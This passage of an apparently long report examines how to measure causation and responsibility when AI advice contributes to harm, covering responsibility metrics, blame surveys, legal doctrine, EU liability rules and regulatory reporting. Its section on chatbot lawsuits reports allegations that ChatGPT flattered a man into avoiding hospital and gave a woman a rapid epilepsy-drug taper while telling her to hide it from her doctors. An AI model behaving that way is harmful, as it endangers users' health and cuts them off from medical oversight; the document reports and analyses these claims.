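Across the six conditions in the two experiments, predicted and measured shares correlated at 0.98. The model therefore ranked the conditions well, but a correlation can be that high even when some predictions are off by 30 points. Felt responsibility also tracked measured responsibility closely on average, but it depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on what they had contributed. A doctor who says "I was only following the tool" may therefore be expressing an opinion about how good the tool is.

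### One decision at a time

We can infer little from an average of 73% about the doctor who cancelled the woman's scan, because that doctor might always follow the label or almost never do so. We also cannot calculate the ratio for a single event, because entropy describes a distribution and a single event supplies only one value.

In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through a trader's unauthorised deals. The bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) use the case to ask whether people should always be held responsible for ignoring a warning, given how many warnings are false. They propose two measures of human responsibility in a single event.

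The first is the person's share of the information behind the decision. It requires three estimates of how likely the danger was: one based on the system's output alone, one based on the person's observations alone, and one based on both.

share = D(combined, system alone) / [D(combined, system alone) + D(combined, person alone)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In Douer and Meyer's example, a system raises an alert, the person dismisses it, and the danger turns out to be real. The alert alone implies a 72% chance of danger, the person's observations alone imply 1%, and combining the two correctly gives 8%. The distance from the combined estimate is 0.58 for the alert and 0.16 for the person's observations, so the person supplied 79% of the information.

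The second measure is how reasonable the action was, given everything the person knew. It compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best one available:

reasonableness = e^(value of the chosen action) / e^(value of the best action)

Dismissing the alert had the higher expected value, so that decision scores 100%, although such decisions go wrong 8% of the time. Similarly, a doctor who dismissed a "high risk" label after a reassuring examination could have contributed most of the information behind a fatal decision and still have chosen well.

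Both measures assume that the person combined the information correctly, which an investigator usually can't check. The second also depends on the units of value. In a case where the options are closer in value, Douer and Meyer give the worse option a score of 78%. Rescaling the same payoffs so that every number is ten times larger would lower the score to about 9%. The measure is fairly reliable when one option is clearly better, but an investigator is less likely to need it then.

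### Counting changes and sharing out a total

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, build on an earlier version of Halpern and Pearl's account of actual causation. They ask how many other facts would have to change before the outcome depended on a particular cause:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each winning voter's degree is 1. Similarly, if the label and a senior colleague would each have been enough to persuade the doctor, each has a degree of 1/2.

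If the doctor relied on the label alone, no other changes are needed to make either the label or the doctor's decision decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The degrees can therefore add up to more than 1. They measure how close each cause came to being decisive and don't divide responsibility between the causes.

Researchers often divide responsibility using the Shapley value, which economists first used to share out the gains from cooperation. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) illustrates it with two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. Neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have given the first car an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance.

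| First car | Second car | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| brakes | brakes | 12% |
| doesn't brake | brakes | 60% |
| brakes | doesn't brake | 20% |
| doesn't brake | doesn't brake | 100% |

The first car's failure to brake adds 48 points to the risk if the second car brakes (60 − 12) and 80 points if it doesn't (100 − 20), so its responsibility is the average, 64 points. The second car's failure adds 8 or 40 points, which average 24. Together they are responsible for 88 points. Neither is responsible for the other 12, because that much risk would have remained even if both had braked. The first car is responsible for more because it had the better chance of stopping.

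Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, show why this method is attractive. The Shapley value is the only division that meets their three conditions: the shares must add up to the group's total, renaming the parties must not change the shares, and a party that contributes more to every possible group must not get a smaller share.

Friedenberg and Halpern also use this method when no one person's conduct would have changed the outcome. Suppose a lake's fish will die out if at least 10 of 100 fishermen overfish, and all 100 do. The fish would still have died out if any one of them had stopped, but the group is plainly to blame if it could easily have coordinated. Friedenberg and Halpern first work out the group's blame, allowing for how difficult coordination would have been, and then divide it among the members.

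The first condition is open to challenge. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher D. E. Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from its ingredients in combination, so no single ingredient supplies a measurable part of it. The objection applies well to advice. If the death required both a wrong label and a doctor who trusted it, there may be no fact about which contributed more, and any division of responsibility would be only a convention.

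### What each party should have known

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin criticise earlier methods based on actual causation and the Shapley value for tending to blame whoever contributes most to a task, which can seem unfair. They also object that these methods use the probabilities that actually held, when for AI it matters more what a trustworthy system should have taken into account.

Their alternative starts from a structural causal model, a set of equations that state what depends on what. They compare the chance of a bad outcome under the arrangement in use with the chance if a human had decided alone:

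blameworthiness = max(0, P(harm with the AI) − P(harm with a human alone))

They then reduce the result if the AI made decisions cheaper or faster. On the earlier figures, 12% of patients like the woman die with a "low risk" label and 7.8% die without one, a difference of 4.2 percentage points before any reduction. Across all the hospital's patients, the figure could be zero, because correct warnings may prevent more deaths than wrong labels cause.

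For a single outcome, the method classifies the harm as "avoidable" or "inevitable" rather than giving percentages. The AI and whoever designed the mechanism for referring cases to a person are responsible for avoidable harms, and for inevitable harms in cases the AI never referred. If the AI did refer the case, the human who decided is responsible for an inevitable harm.

The second criticism is only partly fair. Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, and calculate blame as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected to bear. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one who fired the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern also discuss a doctor whose drug kills a patient through an unexpected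 side effect, and suggest calculating blame from what the doctor *should* have known instead of what the doctor knew. Friedenberg and Halpern allow the same substitution. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin add a standard for the AI itself, though someone still has to decide how high to set it.

### One death, several answers

In the case with full records, the doctor ordered a scan and cancelled it two minutes after opening the label. We assume that the doctor would have gone ahead with the scan if the label had been correct or absent, and that the scan would have saved the patient.

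| Method | Doctor | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| ResQu, averaged over many patients | 73% | 27% |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value, if the doctor's conduct was "following the label" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value, if the doctor's conduct was "cancelling the scan" | 1 | 0 |
| Qi, Schölkopf and Jin | none | all, together with its designers |

The two Shapley rows differ only in how they describe what the doctor did. A doctor who follows labels would have scanned the patient if the label had been right, so the harm required both the doctor and the tool. If we instead describe the conduct as cancelling the scan, the harm occurs whatever the tool displayed, and the tool's contribution disappears. A lawyer for the developer would presumably prefer this second description. Mu and Najib's method fits the first better because it assesses strategies, meaning what an agent does in each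 situation.

In the last row, the doctor bears no responsibility because a human alone would have ordered the scan. This seems too generous to someone who dropped a justified suspicion in two minutes. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin wrote their rules for systems that decide some cases without a person, and the rules have no category for a person who sees every case and trusts the AI too much.

These methods help make assumptions explicit, but none of them measures a share that exists independently of the method. Anyone who reports the tool's contribution as 27% or 50% should name the method and state what they assumed each party could have done instead.

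### How ordinary people assign cause and blame

People who judge these cases seldom use formulas. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two surveys on bail decisions, each with about 200 US residents. The respondents were younger, more educated and more liberal than the US population. Each read eight cases based on real defendants in Broward County, Florida.

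In the first survey, a judge received advice from either an AI program or another human judge and always followed it. Respondents rated AI and human advisers similarly for causing the outcome, deserving blame and owing compensation. Blame and compensation were among the lowest-rated kinds of responsibility for both. Respondents were more willing to say that a human adviser had the task, the authority and the necessary skills. They also agreed strongly that advisers should justify their advice, though slightly less strongly for an AI. Most of this pattern held in the second survey, where the AI made the decision itself.

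In the first survey, Lima and colleagues didn't ask respondents about the judge who followed the advice. Their results therefore show that people will blame an AI adviser about as much as a human one, but not how they would divide blame between the adviser and the person advised.

Carro and Lagnado (2026) report five online studies in the March 2026 version of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, with 50 British and American participants in the first study and about 160 in each of the others. In every story, someone lost money because a human and an AI between them had hacked bank accounts. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so the ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total. The table shows average ratings from the second and third studies.

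| What happened | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Human orders hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| AI orders hacking, human does it | 83 | 57 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 92 | about 26 | 94 | about 26 |

Participants held the human more responsible than the AI, whether the human ordered the hacking or carried it out. The third row is the closest to advice, since the AI speaks and the human acts. But someone who follows an order to commit an obvious crime is in a very different position from a doctor who believes a wrong label in good faith.

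In the second and third rows, participants thought that removing either the human or the AI would have made the loss about equally unlikely, yet they rated the human as more of a cause. Their idea of a cause evidently includes more than the but-for test. Carro and Lagnado suggest that it also depends on intention and on how freely each party acted. An investigator who asks a witness "What caused this?" may therefore get a different answer from one who asks "Would it have happened anyway?"

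The ratings also depended on who else was in the story. In the fourth study, the AI's developer had either skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants rated the developer as a strong cause and lowered their ratings of the user, but not of the AI. In the fifth, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. When the user had only asked for money, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, though the user's actions were the same. An incident report that lists the tool's components separately might, for no good reason, make the doctor look less responsible.

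Carro and Lagnado note that earlier studies conflict. People blamed humans less than the system in stories about self-driving cars, but a 2025 healthcare study found roughly similar judgements of both. The results for bank hacking may not apply to hospitals.

### Who should answer for the harm

One view is that whoever makes the final decision remains responsible for it. The doctor can examine the patient, ask about a swollen calf and overrule the label, while the software does not understand the consequences. If doctors could pass responsibility to the tool, they would have less reason to check it. Lima and colleagues describe Champagne and Tonkens's version of this view, in which people who supervise autonomous systems should willingly accept responsibility for deploying them.

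The usual reply is that the power to refuse may be only formal. A doctor with two minutes per patient and no access to the tool's reasoning can't meaningfully check its advice. Someone whose judgment is much worse than the system's may even do harm by overruling it, as the students in Douer and Meyer's experiment did.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a nominal human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and its makers. Lawton and colleagues similarly argue that clinicians become "liability sinks". Douer and Meyer add that people who contributed very little may also blame themselves. The bank-hacking studies make the worry more plausible, because participants readily picked out the human even when the AI had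 given the order.

But not every human in the loop is a crumple zone. In the case with full records, the doctor had enough evidence to order a scan and could have left the order in place. To use Elish's argument, an investigator would need to show that a competent person with the same information, time and authority would probably not have caught the error. Otherwise the argument could excuse ordinary carelessness.

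A third group would assign responsibility to the people who design and deploy the arrangement. They choose the cut-off for "low risk", where the label appears, how many patients each doctor sees and whether anyone tests the result. They can also foresee errors that look like bad luck to a single doctor, and any correction they make protects every later patient. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's rules tend to support this view.

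But designers never meet the patient, and even a well-designed tool will be wrong about some people. If designers had to answer for every missed clot, they could protect themselves by labelling nearly everyone "high risk". Doctors would then learn to ignore the warnings, as already happens with alarms in intensive care. Responsibility can also get lost among the developer, the hospital that chose the settings and the supplier of the data.

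The three views conflict less than they seem to, because one party's responsibility needn't reduce another's. The most useful test is probably what each party could have done to prevent the harm, and how easily. The doctor in the full-records case could have kept the scan order, and should be held responsible for cancelling it. If the hospital also knew that the tool underestimated risk in young women and left the label on the screen, it is at least as responsible.

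## What courts require as proof of causation

A court can hold the doctor, the hospital and the developer liable for the same death, but the family has to prove causation against each. The family might claim that the developer's tool was a defective product rather than that the developer was negligent, but would still have to prove that the defect caused the death.

### More likely than not

Civil courts in the US and England generally treat a fact as proven if it is more likely than not to be true. Claimants in English negligence cases have to prove both breach and causation to this standard (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). In the invented example of the woman with chest pain, her family would get nothing if the probability of causation were 37% and full compensation if it were 75%.

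The 37% figure comes from comparing the "low risk" label with no label, and the 75% figure from comparing it with a correct label. The family would argue for the second comparison, since courts normally consider what would have happened if the wrongful conduct had been lawful. But the lawful alternative to a defective tool is a sound one, which would still mislabel some patients. Suppose a sound tool would have shown "high risk" for only half of the patients like her. Doctors would then have scanned 60% of them (half at 95% and half at 25%), the same share as with no label, and the probability would again be 37%. The family therefore needs evidence of what a better tool would have shown for this patient. Most US states already require people who sue a manufacturer to show that a reasonable, safer design existed, according to Mello and Guha's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*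 (2024).

If the only evidence is a comparison between groups, the excess fraction (1 − p₀ / p₁) passes 50% only when the suspected cause more than doubles the risk. A US federal appeals court applied this threshold in 1995 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. The label raises deaths from 78 to 120 per 1,000, or about 1.5 times, so it would not meet the threshold. The threshold can be too strict, because without monotonicity (the assumption that the suspected cause never prevents the harm), the excess fraction is only a lower limit on the probability of causation.

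A probability above 50% may not be enough either. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car into a parked one, and only one company had a licence to run buses on that street. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the exclusive licence did not prove the bus was the company's. By the same reasoning, a judge might reject a 75% probability based entirely on other doctors' habits, but accept a record of this doctor cancelling a scan.

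Courts also tend to consider one causal link at a time. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the label changed the decision and an 80% chance that a scan would have saved her. Jurors who consider the two questions separately could answer yes to each and find for the family, though the chance of both is only 48%. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem.

In English law, a doctor who negligently failed to act can't escape liability by showing that she would have made another negligent choice anyway. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor failed to attend a child with breathing difficulties and said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come. The House of Lords asked whether that was true, and then whether leaving the tube out would have been negligent. It found that a reasonable doctor could have made that choice, so the claim failed.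 If the hospital argues that the woman's doctor would have sent her home even without the label, her family can reply that doing so would also have been negligent. That reply doesn't help against the developer, which is responsible only if the label made a difference.

### Substantial factors and later decisions

California jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The standard jury instruction defines this as more than a remote or trivial factor, though not necessarily the only cause. The instruction normally adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the test is usually no easier to meet than the but-for test. The main exception is overdetermination. If the label and the senior colleague both persuaded the doctor at the same moment, and either would have been enough, the label could still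 be a substantial factor. Otherwise, the 37% fails and the 75% passes, as before.

The developer might also argue that the doctor's decision was an intervening cause that broke the chain of causation. Courts consider whether the later act was foreseeable, as well as how culpable the later actor was. A doctor who relies on a risk label is using it as its maker intended, so the argument would probably fail. It would be stronger if the doctor had used the tool on a kind of patient the instructions clearly excluded.

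Foreseeability also limits which harms count. The British judge Lord Hoffmann gave the example of a doctor who carelessly tells a mountaineer that his knee is sound. The mountaineer goes on an expedition he would otherwise have skipped and suffers an injury unrelated to his knee. The advice is a but-for cause of the injury, yet the doctor is not liable.

The UK Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Meadows v Khan* (2021). A woman consulted her doctor to find out whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and the doctor wrongly reassured her. Her son was born with haemophilia and, separately, autism. With correct advice she would have ended the pregnancy, but she recovered only the costs of his haemophilia, because that was the risk she had asked about.

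The woman in the emergency department died of a clot, the condition the label was meant to detect, so this limit would not stop her family's claim. The claim would probably fail if she had survived the clot and died years later of a lung tumour that the scan would have revealed by chance.

### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Under the learned-intermediary rule, which most US states apply to prescription drugs and many medical devices, a manufacturer fulfils its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the doctor, because the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risk. The developer of a clinical AI tool could argue that the rule should also apply to its tool, since only the doctor sees the label, but courts have not settled how far the rule covers clinical software. The rule concerns warnings, so it would not defeat a claim that the tool was badly designed.

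If the warning was inadequate, the family has to show that a better one would have changed what happened. The third comparison case therefore keeps the "low risk" label but adds a warning that the tool underestimates risk in young women. Suppose doctors who saw that warning would scan 50% of such patients instead of 25%. The chance that the missing warning changed the decision is (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 33%, and the chance that it changed whether she survived is 27%. The family could therefore lose the warning claim and still win the design claim.

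In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case brought by a patient who had received electroconvulsive therapy, the California Supreme Court accepted another way to prove causation. Even if the doctor would still have recommended the treatment, a patient can show that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused. The woman's family might similarly argue that she would have asked for a scan if the doctor had told her about the tool's weakness.

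### Paying for a lost chance

Some courts soften the all-or-nothing rule by treating a lost chance of survival as an injury in itself. The Massachusetts high court adopted this approach for medical negligence in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). It gave the example of a patient whose chance of survival falls from 45% to 15%:

compensation = full damages × (chance with proper care − chance after the negligence)

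The patient's family would get 30% of full damages, but the probability of necessity is 35% if the negligence never saves anyone. Of 100 such patients, 85 die, and the negligence accounts for 30 of those deaths.

The House of Lords rejected the loss-of-chance approach for personal injury in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a doctor's mistake had reduced a cancer patient's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. California's appeal courts have rejected it too.

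The rule may not help the woman's family even where courts accept it. Judges developed it for cases where it was doubtful that treatment would have worked, but in her case treatment would have had an 80% chance of working. The main doubt is whether the label influenced the doctor. A court would have to extend the rule to cover that doubt before it could award, say, 37% of full damages.

| Rule | At 37% | At 75% |
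|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | family loses | family can win |
| Substantial factor (California) | loses, unless another cause was also sufficient | can win |
| Intervening cause | doctor's reliance probably doesn't break the chain | same |
| Foreseeability | death from a clot is foreseeable | same |
| Learned intermediary | an adequate warning to the doctor defeats only the warning claim | same |
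| Lost chance | partial payment possible in some places | not needed |

### What decided cases show

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 US court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, in healthcare and elsewhere. Some concerned software for managing care, such as *Lowe v. Cerner*, in which the court upheld a claim that a confusing screen had misled physicians about what they had scheduled. Others concerned software inside devices, such as *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, in which a patient received a lethal dose of morphine after someone made an error while reprogramming an infusion pump.

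The case closest to the woman's is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023). A heart-screening program wrongly gave a "normal" result for a young adult whose relatives had been born with heart defects. The physicians relied on it, and the patient died within weeks. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial on the allegation that they should have questioned the result or reached the right one themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence agreement gave physicians the final decision.

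A contract can decide who is liable for the advice before anyone examines what effect the advice had. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) warn in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* that even when several parties share liability, the physician may bear a share disproportionate to their actual involvement.

Claimants often lose because they can't identify a specific design flaw. Mello and Guha report that claimants must show how and why the software made an error, not only that it made one. When a tool works better for some groups than others, it is also hard to prove that a physician should have known the output was unreliable for a particular patient. Federal law blocks some state claims about devices that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared. These disputes mostly concern defects, duties and who can sue whom, so they give little guidance on how to prove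 that advice changed a doctor's mind.

A later, smaller count focuses on healthcare AI. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems for Healthcare* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) lists 12 US legal cases and 19 other reported harms from 2021 to 2024, and does not present the list as complete. Eleven of the 12 cases involved clinical decision-making, in a broad sense that includes insurers using AI to refuse to pay for care.

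### How mock jurors treat a radiologist who disagreed with AI

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues had about 1,300 US adults judge a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
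| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Compared with having no AI, disagreeing with a correct AI raised support for the patient by 17 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 14 in the cancer case. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, support for the patient didn't fall significantly. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong tended to help the defence.

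These verdicts reflect views about fault more than causation. The AI's finding is some evidence that a careful reader could have seen the abnormality, but it has no bearing on whether earlier treatment would have saved the patient. If doctors expect juries to react this way, they may follow AI advice they believe is wrong.

An earlier experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) suggests that jurors consider both standard practice and the AI's advice. About 2,000 US adults judged a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more reasonable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice gave the physician no similar protection.

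### When the user makes the decision

With a consumer chatbot, usually no doctor stands between the advice and the harm, so the disputed link in the chain of causation is the user's own choice. Courts have often been unsympathetic to people injured by following published advice. In 1991, a US federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might be one.

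In 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker could try the same defence, but a chatbot tailors its answer to one person and responds to doubts, which weakens the comparison with a newspaper.

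#### Scott Winters

Winters, a pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) contains his allegations, which are not findings. It describes dizzy spells from 4 June 2025, including one on 8 June that made him abandon a sermon. According to the complaint, emergency workers examined him and told him he appeared stable.

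ChatGPT, using the GPT-4o model, allegedly diagnosed the user with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It encouraged him to rest in a recliner. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". Hours before his collapse, he asked about tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was "not something dangerous". On 13 July, doctors found massive clots in both lungs.

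Dated messages are much better evidence than most doctors' notes because they record what Winters read and some of what he was thinking beforehand. But they don't show whether the chatbot changed his decision. He had apparently already stayed away from hospital when he mentioned his church, doctors had dismissed his symptoms for years, and the emergency workers had just reassured him. Dizziness might have kept him in the recliner anyway. However, the complaint alleges that he repeatedly raised seeking care and that ChatGPT discouraged him.

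The medical link combines two theories. The first is that the advice to stay still caused the clots, and the complaint says his doctors attributed the embolism to lack of movement. The second is that the advice delayed treatment for clots he already had. The complaint also says smaller embolisms possibly caused his earlier symptoms. If they caused the first dizzy spells, some clots formed before ChatGPT told him to rest. That would weaken the first theory but strengthen the second, because a hospital might have found the clots in June.

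OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026). He added that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions or outcomes oversimplifies a bigger challenge. This mainly disputes the link between the advice and Winters's decisions. But Winters only has to prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his harm, not the only cause. If a jury found that he had also been careless, California law would normally reduce his compensation rather than end the claim.

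Winters also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. A court could presume carelessness if it agreed that the company had broken a law meant to protect patients, but Winters would still have to prove that the violation caused his injury. One of the two statutes he relies on took effect in January 2026, months after the embolism.

#### Bowen Wan

Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) gives the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Gueta (2026), in the Hebrew-language *Don't Tell the Doctor*, reports that Wan thought her anti-seizure drug, lamotrigine, was making it hard to find words at a time when she needed a new job to stay in the US. Her parents sued OpenAI in California in October, alleging that GPT-4o gave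 her a plan to reduce her dose from 400 mg to zero in 25 days, told her to hide the plan from her doctors and encouraged her to continue with it when she had seizures.

If Wan followed a dose-by-dose plan, that would be strong evidence of reliance. But she already had a reason to stop the drug, so her parents would need to show that without the plan she would have kept taking it or come off it more safely, for example because a doctor would have known she was stopping.

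The link from the taper to her death is also open to dispute. Sudden unexpected death kills roughly one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, including some who take their medication, and uncontrolled seizures raise the risk. The Straits Times reports that doctors called the taper unsafe and said it could trigger seizures, which is evidence of general causation. Messages showing that her seizures became more frequent as the dose fell would be evidence about her own case.

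The parents say the plan contradicted the drug's approved instructions. The US prescribing information advises a taper of at least two weeks, so the argument may depend less on how quickly the plan stopped the drug than on stopping an effective drug without medical supervision.

According to Gueta, OpenAI replied that Wan had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available and that the company has since improved ChatGPT's responses in sensitive and urgent situations. The reply doesn't address whether the advice caused her death. Because that version has been retired, outside experts can't re-run it unless OpenAI gives them access.

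As of 28 October, no court had tested the claim that tapering off an epilepsy drug contributed to the daughter's death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). Coverage of Winters's suit reports no ruling on causation either. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a similar claim by the mother of a man who died of an overdose, so a ruling in any of these cases could influence the others.

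### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU is changing its law to make such claims easier to prove. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, even when it runs in the cloud. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

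National law sets the standard of proof. German judges generally must be certain enough to have no reasonable doubt, so even a 75% probability of causation might not be enough without one of the directive's presumptions.

Under the directive, once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the raw evidence is millions of lines of logs. Defendants can request evidence too, so a chatbot user might have to hand over messages that show what they had already decided.

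If proof is still missing, the court may have to presume it.

| The court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| a defect | the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required |
| a defect | the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| a defect | an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage |
| a causal link | the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
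| a defect, a causal link or both | proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical or scientific reasons, and the claimant shows that the missing element is likely |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. If the emergency tool's developer refuses to disclose how well the tool works for young women, the court presumes a defect. Death from an untreated clot is a typical result of using a tool that underestimates clots, so the court might then presume causation as well. The developer could rebut this with a log showing that the doctor cancelled the scan before opening the label, or with a pathologist's evidence that the clot formed the next day. If the developer has no such evidence, the family might win without proving that the doctor relied on the label.

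A court could reasonably reject that last step, because whether damage is "typical" of a defect may depend on how often doctors act on the output. The directive doesn't give a number for "likely" in the final presumption. In the ordinary sense of the word, 75% would qualify and 37% would not.

A third party's contribution doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so the developer would owe the family just as much even if the doctor was careless too. The injured person's own fault can reduce or remove liability, which matters more for chatbot users. The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A loan applicant who lost only money because of a wrong credit score couldn't claim under it.

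The status of chatbots' answers is less clear. The directive's preamble says that information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product. OpenAI's software would be a product, but a court would have to decide whether a dangerous answer is a defect in that software or merely wrong information, like the horseradish column.

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have covered fault-based claims, such as one against a hospital that used a tool carelessly. In some cases, it would have let courts presume that the defendant's fault had influenced the AI's output. It would not have let them presume that the output had led to the harm, on the assumption that advice to a human decision-maker raised no special difficulty. Berz disagrees, arguing that spurious correlations and opaque reasoning make it unrealistic to expect clinicians to understand and question every recommendation.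 Fault claims now depend on national law.

### Inferences from missing AI evidence

Berz argues that English courts can already draw an adverse inference when a party fails to preserve or disclose AI evidence within its control, meaning they assume the missing evidence would have hurt that party. A defendant should not be better off because its system is opaque. Berz presents this approach as consistent with existing case law and more limited than reversing the burden of proof, which English courts sometimes did in medical cases but have since restricted.

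Such an inference could decide the woman's case. Suppose a hospital is twice as likely to withhold a log that shows reliance as one that doesn't. If the hospital fails to produce the log, the Bayesian method described earlier puts the chance that the label changed the decision at 64%, up from 47%, and the chance that it made the difference to her survival at 51%, up from 37%. But nobody has measured how much more likely hospitals are to withhold damaging logs, so a judge would have to rely on common sense.

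In *Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority* (1998), the English Court of Appeal accepted an inference against the defendant on causation after a doctor who could have explained what he would have done chose not to give evidence. The claimant first needed some evidence on the point, even if it was weak, and an innocent explanation for the missing evidence can defeat the inference. If the tool never recorded which labels doctors opened, the hospital hasn't withheld anything, though the family could ask whether it should have bought a tool that did.

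Courts should also infer from missing evidence only what that evidence could have shown. A lost display log can support the conclusion that the doctor saw the label, but not that a scan would have saved the patient. If the developer deleted the log, the court should not hold the deletion against a doctor who had no control over it.

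## Regulators' reporting rules and the records an investigation needs

A court decides whether a defendant should pay for a past event. A regulator that learns of the same event usually has a smaller decision to make first, such as whether to question the developer or look for similar cases, so it can act on weaker proof of causation.

Let p be the probability that an AI system contributed to a harm, m the cost of ignoring a real hazard and c the cost of investigating a false alarm. Investigating is worthwhile if p × m is greater than (1 − p) × c, which is the same as

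p > c / (c + m)

If ignoring a real hazard is as bad as acting on a false one, the threshold is 50%, as in most civil courts. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. In the invented case of the woman with chest pain, there was a 37% chance that the "low risk" label caused the harm, compared with showing no label. Her family would lose in court on that figure, but a regulator would have good reason to investigate.

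Regulators also see many cases. Suppose ten hospitals each report a death like hers. All ten families would lose in court, yet the label probably caused three or four of the deaths. If the cases are independent, the chance that it caused none is about 1%. The reports would justify an investigation, but they wouldn't prove that the label kills people, because a mistaken assumption behind the 37% would affect all ten cases. Regulators would need stronger evidence to withdraw the tool, because patients would also lose its correct warnings.

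US device law requires a manufacturer to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury, including through user error. Under the rules, a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm.

### What the AI Act asks providers to report

The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, imposes a similar duty. Under *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. High-risk systems include many medical devices and AI used for hiring, credit scoring and assessing offenders.

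A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

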